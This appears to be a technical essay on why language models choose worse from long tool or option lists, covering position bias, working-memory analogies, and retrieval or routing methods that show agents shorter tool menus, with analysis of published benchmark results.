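People often handle large sets with shortcuts, such as taking the first option that is good enough or accepting a default. Lin and colleagues found what looks like a similar pattern in language models. With 160 diagnoses to choose from, Llama-3.1-8B made 81% of its choices from the first fifth of the list, and choices moved further towards the front as lists grew. The reason can't be quite the same, though, because a shopper who stops early saves the effort of looking at the rest, while a language model normally processes the entire prompt before it writes anything.

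A constant bias can also become more visible on a longer list. A chooser might give the correct candidate 20 times the weight of any other, and multiply the weight of every candidate in the first fifth of the list by 4.5. If the correct candidate is equally likely to be anywhere, this chooser makes 32% of its choices from the first fifth with 5 candidates and 52% with 160. The share rises because the chooser makes more errors on the longer list, and those errors fall disproportionately in the part it favours. Llama's crowding is stronger than this, so its bias may have grown, but a rising share of early choices isn't enough to prove it.

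The most direct sign of overload would be worse choices between the same two options, and the evidence for this is mixed. On HotpotQA, errors grew more slowly than Luce's rule predicts, which gives no hint of overload. On MIMIC, Phi-4-mini's errors grew fast enough to suggest that its comparisons got worse. Rajput and colleagues found that Jev's odds between the same two labels changed more as they added unrelated ones. Overload should push the odds towards even, but their figures give only the size of the change, not its direction.

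Li's experiment on choosing in two stages offers a better clue. The model first chose a group of three near-synonymous skills, then chose one skill from that group. With 60 to 120 skills, GPT-4o-mini was right about 45% of the time when it chose from the full list and 83% to 85% of the time when it chose in stages. GPT-4o improved from about 63% to 72%.

Luce's rule doesn't easily explain the first of these results. Overall accuracy in two stages can't exceed accuracy in the second stage, so GPT-4o-mini must have picked the right skill from the group of three at least 83% of the time. If the odds within the group stayed the same on the full list, a score of 45% would mean that it picked from the right group in at most 54% of cases. In the other cases it would have picked from another group, such as an email skill for a request to add numbers. That seems unlikely for a model that scored 100%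 with 20 distinct skills. GPT-4o-mini probably found the same three skills harder to tell apart on the longer list.

Overload is only one possible reason for the second stage's high score. That stage also has a much shorter prompt and puts every skill near the top. The score is suspicious too, because a request to add numbers gives no reason to prefer "Calculate Sum" to "Compute Total", yet only one is marked correct. Listing order or matching words may have helped the model find that skill among the three. Repeating the test with skills that do different jobs, in random order and with prompts of equal length, would show whether the effect is real.

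### The analogy with working memory

Li argues that models have a limited capacity for selecting skills, similar to human working memory, partly because accuracy stays nearly flat for small skill libraries and then falls. Li compares this pattern with Miller's "magical number seven", a classic estimate of how many items people can hold in immediate memory, and with cognitive load theory, which says that performance drops sharply when a task exceeds working memory. Li also points out that similar skills interfere with each other, as similar memories do in people. Sorting skills into groups helps, much as chess masters remember a position as a few familiar patterns instead of separate pieces.

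Interference is well supported, but it doesn't require a capacity limit. Li cites Shepard's law, under which the chance of confusing two things falls exponentially as the psychological distance between them grows. Luce's rule gives nearly the same formula, but uses the difference in value between two tools instead of distance. Both predict many errors on a short menu of near-duplicates and few errors even on a long menu of very different tools.

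A limit isn't needed to explain why accuracy stays flat at first and then falls, either. Two simple choosers that have constant ability and only confuse skills within a category produce curves close to those Li fitted. The supposed limit is also far above the human limit of seven or eight, since accuracy had halved at 84 to 92 skills.

Two of Li's experiments count against the analogy more directly. Longer instructions should have used up some of the capacity, but they had no clear effect. Similar competitors caused many errors in libraries well below the supposed limit, while 20 distinct skills caused none. Li's theory accounts for this with a separate penalty for similarity, but it is then unclear how much of the decline the capacity limit explains.

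A person tested on immediate memory has to remember the items after they are gone, but an agent's menu of tools stays in its prompt while it chooses, so the model can use every definition as it writes the tool's name. Long prompts can still lower accuracy, but forgetting is apparently not always the reason, since Llama-3.1-8B could still recite nearly all the problems in tests by Du and colleagues.

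If a model could handle only a fixed number of options, its performance should drop at roughly the same number whatever the options were. GPT-5.4 handled 500 irrelevant tools in GatewayBench but lost accuracy with 160 diagnoses on MIMIC. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit, although task success can hide some selection errors.

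## Showing the model fewer tools

A developer can try to avoid the errors that occur with long tool lists by showing the model only some of the available tools. The model can then choose the correct tool only if the search that builds the shorter list includes it. Some papers report gains only for requests where the search found the correct tool. In some tests, agents did worse with a shorter list.

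### How the menu gets shorter

The simplest method is retrieval. Suppose a catalogue has 200 tools and a user writes "Move my dentist's appointment to Friday". Before the model receives anything, a search program scores how well each tool definition matches the request. The model then receives only the five highest-scoring tools and chooses among them as usual, with no indication that the other 195 exist.

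The scores usually come from shared words or from embeddings. BM25, a common word-matching method, gives a tool credit for each word it shares with the request, and more for rare words. It would struggle here because the description of `update_event`, "Change an event in the calendar", shares no words with the request. Embeddings are better at connecting an appointment with an event. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on MetaTool, a benchmark with 199 tools. BM25 ranked the correct tool first for 33% of requests, and a small embedding model did so for 60%.

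With on-demand search, the model writes the query itself. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* describes one version, in which the developer still sends every definition but marks most of them as deferred. At first the model sees only the search tool and any tools the developer left unmarked, ideally the three to five it uses most. When it needs another tool, it searches using ordinary words or a text pattern. Anthropic's server returns up to five matching tools, unless the model asks for more, and adds their full definitions to the conversation. The model then calls one of them or searches again.

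A model that searches for tools itself can turn "appointment" into "calendar event" and try other words if the first query finds nothing. But it needs some indication that a suitable tool exists, so Anthropic advises developers to list the available categories in the system prompt. The tools it finds also stay available for the rest of the conversation, so after four searches it may again have 20 tools to choose from.

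Two-stage routing divides the tools into groups. For a calendar request, the model first picks the calendar group from a list of short group descriptions, then sees the tools in that group and picks one. OpenAI's *Tool search* describes a similar arrangement, in which the model initially sees only the name and description of each namespace (a named group of functions) or MCP server. OpenAI recommends fewer than 10 functions per namespace.

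If the developer defers a single function outside any group, the model still sees the function's name and description, and tool search withholds little more than the parameter schema. This shortens the prompt but leaves the model with just as many tools to choose from.

### The cost of a missed tool

If a request has one correct tool and the agent searches once, then

overall accuracy = retrieval recall × accuracy when the correct tool is shown.

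A shorter list usually raises the second factor and lowers the first. In the hypothetical example below, a model chooses from all 200 tools, from five tools picked by a good search, or from five picked by a poor search.

| | Full menu | Good search | Poor search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval recall | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Accuracy when the correct tool is shown | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 89% | 75% |

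The good search raises overall accuracy by nine points and the poor one lowers it by five, although the model chooses equally well from both short lists. A search raises accuracy only if its recall is above 80/94, or about 85%.

A model that handles long menus well needs a much better search to benefit from a shortlist. If it scored 92% on the full menu and 94% on a shortlist containing the right tool, the search would have to include that tool more than 98% of the time to improve accuracy. This may be why Rai's shortlist improved the weakest of three models by 20 points but lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score by three.

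Two-stage routing follows the same formula, with the choice of group replacing the search. If the model picks the right group 97% of the time and the right tool within it 97% of the time, it picks the right tool 94% of the time overall. Each further level adds another chance of error, unless the agent can go back and try a different group.

Li favors routing, arguing that it can keep each stage below the size at which accuracy starts to fall, and cites research on computer menus that found 4 to 8 items per level worked best. Routing raised accuracy in Li's own test, but the groups consisted of near-synonyms, so the size of the gain is doubtful. Grouping also helped Llama-3.1-8B when Lin and colleagues tried it on documents.

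The formula is harder to apply when an agent can search repeatedly, because a second search may find a tool that the first one missed. Even so, missed tools accounted for nearly half of the failed runs examined in LiveMCPBench.

### RAG-MCP and Anthropic's internal tests

In an early study, Gan and Sun's *RAG-MCP* (2025), retrieval raised selection accuracy from 13.62% to 43.13%. The paper also includes a stress test in which the number of tools grows from 1 to 11,100, and Repantis and colleagues cite it as a clear case of accuracy falling as tools are added. These results are now mainly of historical interest. Even with retrieval, the model chose wrongly more often than not, and its baseline of under 14% left far more room for improvement than a current model's would.

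According to Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, the search tool it released in November 2025 raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy on internal MCP evaluations from 49% to 74%, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Opus 4 gained far more percentage points, but the tool removed a similar share of each model's errors, about half for Opus 4 and 42% for Opus 4.5.

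In an example from Anthropic, the definitions of more than 50 MCP tools take about 72,000 tokens, which brings the prompt to about 77,000 before any work begins. With search, the model starts with a search tool of about 500 tokens and loads three to five tools totaling about 3,000 tokens, which brings the prompt to about 8,700.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't name the evaluations, give the number of tasks or tools, or say whether the scores measure correct tool choices or completed tasks. The figures may not come from the example with 50 tools. Anthropic also has an interest in promoting a feature of its own platform, although that is no reason to think the figures are wrong.

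Anthropic's documentation now lists the search tool for models up to Claude Fable 5.2 but gives no accuracy figures for them. It still states that Claude gets worse at picking the right tool beyond 30 to 50 tools. Without search, Opus 4.5 made fewer than half as many errors as Opus 4, so the gain from search may be even smaller for the newer models.

### OpenAI's test on MCP-Atlas

OpenAI introduced tool search with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports a test on 250 tasks from the MCP-Atlas benchmark, with all 36 of the benchmark's servers connected. The model attempted the tasks once with every function shown to it and once with the functions available only through tool search. Tool search reduced total token use by 47% "while achieving the same accuracy". The Next Web (2026) describes this as internal testing.

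OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-5.4*, is more favourable. It claims that tool search "improves tool selection accuracy in real deployments", but gives no figures. The two statements could both be true, since the announcement reports one benchmark and the guide refers to customers' systems, which may have more tools or worse descriptions. Still, in the only comparison with published details, tool search saved tokens but did not improve accuracy.

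*MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) is not well suited to detecting whether showing fewer tools improves tool choice. It scores only the facts in the agent's final answer, so an agent that chooses an unexpected tool but finds the right facts gets full credit. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks that use 220 tools. In the normal set-up, each task shows the model between 6 and 37 tools, of which it needs four on average.

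In that set-up GPT-5.4 passed 70.6% of tasks. Choosing the wrong tool caused 10.0% of its failures, or about 3% of all tasks, according to an automated diagnosis. Even a perfect search could therefore have raised the pass rate by only about three points, which is roughly the standard error of a single run of 250 tasks. Stopping too early was much more common, at 41.4% of failures.

Wrong choices may have been more frequent in OpenAI's test, where the full menu had 220 tools. If so, search either didn't reduce them or prevented some but caused about as many new failures by missing needed tools. OpenAI doesn't report recall or selection accuracy, so we can't tell which happened. The result does show that a strong model can use tool search without obviously doing worse, and for many developers halving token use would be reason enough to adopt it.

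### How long the shortlist should be

With a fixed shortlist, the developer chooses one length for every request. Repantis and colleagues tried to adapt the length to each request, using a measure called bits-over-random. It compares how often the correct tool reaches the list with how often it would do so if the list were random:

bits = log₂(retrieval recall / recall by chance).

When there is one correct tool, a random list of *K* tools from a catalogue of *M* includes it with probability *K*/*M*. Each extra bit in the search's score means that its recall is twice as high relative to this probability. If a developer doubles the length of the list and recall stays the same, the score falls by one bit.

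They then trained a small program to go down the ranked list of tools and decide after each one whether to stop. The program earned a reward only if it had reached the correct tool, and the reward was larger if it stopped sooner. They tested it on 370 functions pooled from BFCL, a function-calling test. The bits in the table were calculated from the published recall figures.

| Search method | List length | Correct tool on the list | By chance | Bits |
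|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Adaptive, average 7.4 | 90.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| BM25 | Fixed at 50 | 90.8% | 13.5% | 2.7 |
| Embeddings | Adaptive, average 1.4 | 85.0% | 0.4% | 7.8 |
| Embeddings | Fixed at 5 | 97.5% | 1.4% | 6.2 |

With BM25, the adaptive list contained the correct tool almost as often as a list of 50 tools and was about a seventh as long, so it could help developers save tokens.

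Bits-over-random can't identify the best list length by itself, because it measures how selective a search is and doesn't account for how well the model chooses. In the embedding results, it scores the list of 1.4 tools higher than the list of five, although the shorter list omits the correct tool in 15% of requests and the longer one in only 2.5%. No model could score above 85% with the shorter list, but a model that chose correctly 88% of the time with the list of five would exceed that.

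An adaptive list is most useful when the correct tool ranks too low to appear on a fixed one. ToolBench has 3,251 tools, with 50 candidates drawn for each request. A fixed list of five misses every correct tool that the search ranks sixth or lower, while the adaptive list included 16.7% of those ranked between sixth and twentieth. But the adaptive list missed some correct tools that the fixed list included, and its overall recall was lower, at 61.9% against 64.7%.

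### Claude Sonnet 4.6 with two tools or five

Repantis and colleagues also tested whether shorter lists help a model choose. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 lists of tools drawn from the same 370 functions for 120 requests and forced it to pick one tool each time. For this test they retrained the program that sets the list length, and its lists averaged 2.2 tools, much shorter than before. Requests of medium difficulty are those for which BM25 ranked the correct tool second to fifth.

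| | Adaptive, average 2.2 | Fixed at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| All requests: correct tool shown | 76.9% | 84.2% |
| All requests: correct choice when shown | 93.1% | 87.1% |
| All requests: overall accuracy | 71.7% | 73.3% |
| Medium requests: correct tool shown | 62.3% | 100% |
| Medium requests: correct choice when shown | 76.8% | 60.9% |
| Medium requests: overall accuracy | 47.8% | 60.9% |

When the correct tool was listed, Claude picked it more often from the shorter lists than from the fixed list. But the fixed list did slightly better overall, by two requests out of 120, because it included the correct tool more often. On medium requests, accuracy with the shorter lists was 16 points higher when the correct tool was listed, but 13 points lower overall.

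The shorter lists' six-point advantage in choosing is also partly due to an easier mix of requests, because those lists left out the correct tool for many of the 23 medium requests. If Claude had kept the same accuracy on easy and medium requests but had the same mix as with the fixed list, it would have scored about 91.7% instead of 93.1%, and the gap would be 4.6 points.

Shorter lists also make a correct choice more likely by chance. A random choice is right about 45% of the time from 2.2 tools and 20% of the time from five. Applying the same correction for chance as for any other menu gives about 87% for the adaptive lists and 84% for the fixed one. When Claude was shown only the correct tool, it scored 100% because it had no alternative.

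The answer key may also count some good choices as errors. Repantis and colleagues cite `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area` as difficult distractors for each other, but judging by their names, either could calculate a triangle's area. Pooling BFCL's tasks puts its many near-duplicate tools in one catalogue, so when the search ranks the tool marked correct second, the tool ranked first may well be a near-duplicate.

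A second run with embeddings produced a wider gap, 96.1% against 84.6% overall and 80.1% against 50.0% on medium requests, so the direction of the result does not depend on BM25. The same objections apply, however, and the lists could make much difference on only a few dozen of the 120 requests.

### Filtering by what the task needs next

Search by similarity ignores what the agent has already done. *ToolChoiceConfusion* tests filters that take this into account. Each of its synthetic tools has a record of the information it needs and produces, so a filter can hide `update_event` until the agent has the event's ID from `search_events`.

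A stricter filter works backwards from the result the user wants to find the shortest sequence of tools that produces it. It then shows the model only the next tool in that sequence, first `search_events` and then `update_event`. The study compared these filters with a full menu and with keyword search on 102 tasks and four models.

| Menu at each step | Average tools shown | Tasks completed | Wrong tools per task |
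|---|---|---|---|
| All tools | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| Ten best keyword matches | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| Five best keyword matches | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| Every tool that can run now | 5.73 | 65% | 1.98 |
| Every tool on the path to the goal | 1.90 | 99% | 0.03 |
| Next tool on the path | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

Keyword search made the agents perform worse, and the drop was larger when they were shown five tools than when they were shown ten. This is probably because the search missed tools the agents needed, although the study does not report recall.

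When the menu showed only tools that could run at that step, agents completed 18 percentage points fewer tasks than with all 100 tools. The correct next tool can always run, so the menu should always have included it, and a missing tool can't explain the drop. With about 400 runs for each method, the difference is too large to be noise. It also conflicts with the random-utility model, in which removing wrong options never makes the right one less likely.

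The hidden tools may have helped the model plan. The full menu shows that `update_event` exists and needs an ID, which is a good reason to search first. If the filter hides `update_event`, `create_event` may look like the closest match to the request. The model did very well with the menu that included every tool on the path, which kept the later tools visible. This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because that menu also removed nearly all the wrong tools.

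The 99% scores are less impressive than they look. When the model is shown only one tool, the filter has already selected it and the model only fills in the arguments. The filter also had a formal statement of the goal and perfect records of what each tool requires and produces, which real catalogues rarely include. The tools returned prepared answers.

The benefit also varied by model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed 48% of tasks with all the tools and 94% with only the next tool. Amazon's Nova 2 Pro Preview rose from 83% to 100%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova 2 Lite already completed every task with 100 tools, so the filter could reduce their token use and wrong calls but not raise their success rate.

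### What a gain says about the cause

Showing the model fewer tools shortens the prompt, reduces the number of options and often changes how similar they are, so any of these could explain a gain in accuracy. With on-demand search, the model also has to describe what it needs before it sees the candidates, and that step alone may improve its choice. Anthropic's results are compatible with all of these explanations.

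Search ranks tools by their resemblance to the request, so it is more likely to remove unrelated tools than ones similar to the correct tool. Luce's rule gives a rough estimate of the effect. For example, a model choosing from 200 tools might prefer the correct one to each of two close rivals by *e*¹, or 2.7 to 1, and to each of the other 197 by *e*⁶, or 403 to 1.

| Menu | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 200 tools | 45% |
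| Search keeps the correct tool, both rivals and two others | 57% |
| All tools except the two rivals | 67% |

Even after the search, the two rival tools cause nearly all the remaining errors, so a developer who still sees wrong choices after adding search should look for tools to merge or rewrite. Anthropic's announcement gives `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel` as names a model might confuse, and a search for "send a notification" would probably return both.

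The test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 provides a little more evidence about cause, because the tool lists were so short that the added text is unlikely to explain the difference in accuracy. Repantis and colleagues estimate about 200 tokens per tool description, so going from 2.2 tools to five would add fewer than 600 tokens. But the extra tools were the next best matches for the request, so the test can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of their similarity.

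OpenAI's result is some evidence that neither length nor the number of tools hurt GPT-5.4 much with 220 tools, provided its searches rarely missed the right one. In *ToolChoiceConfusion*, agents even did worse with a shorter menu that had fewer tools but still included the correct one, so which tools remained evidently mattered more than how many.

A better test would repeat Shen and colleagues' comparison of similar and random distractors on a larger scale. It would cut 200 tools to 20 in two ways, keeping the correct tool with either the 19 most similar distractors or 19 random ones. OpenAI's option to defer individual functions could help test the effect of length, because the model would choose from the same 200 tools with far fewer tokens in its context.
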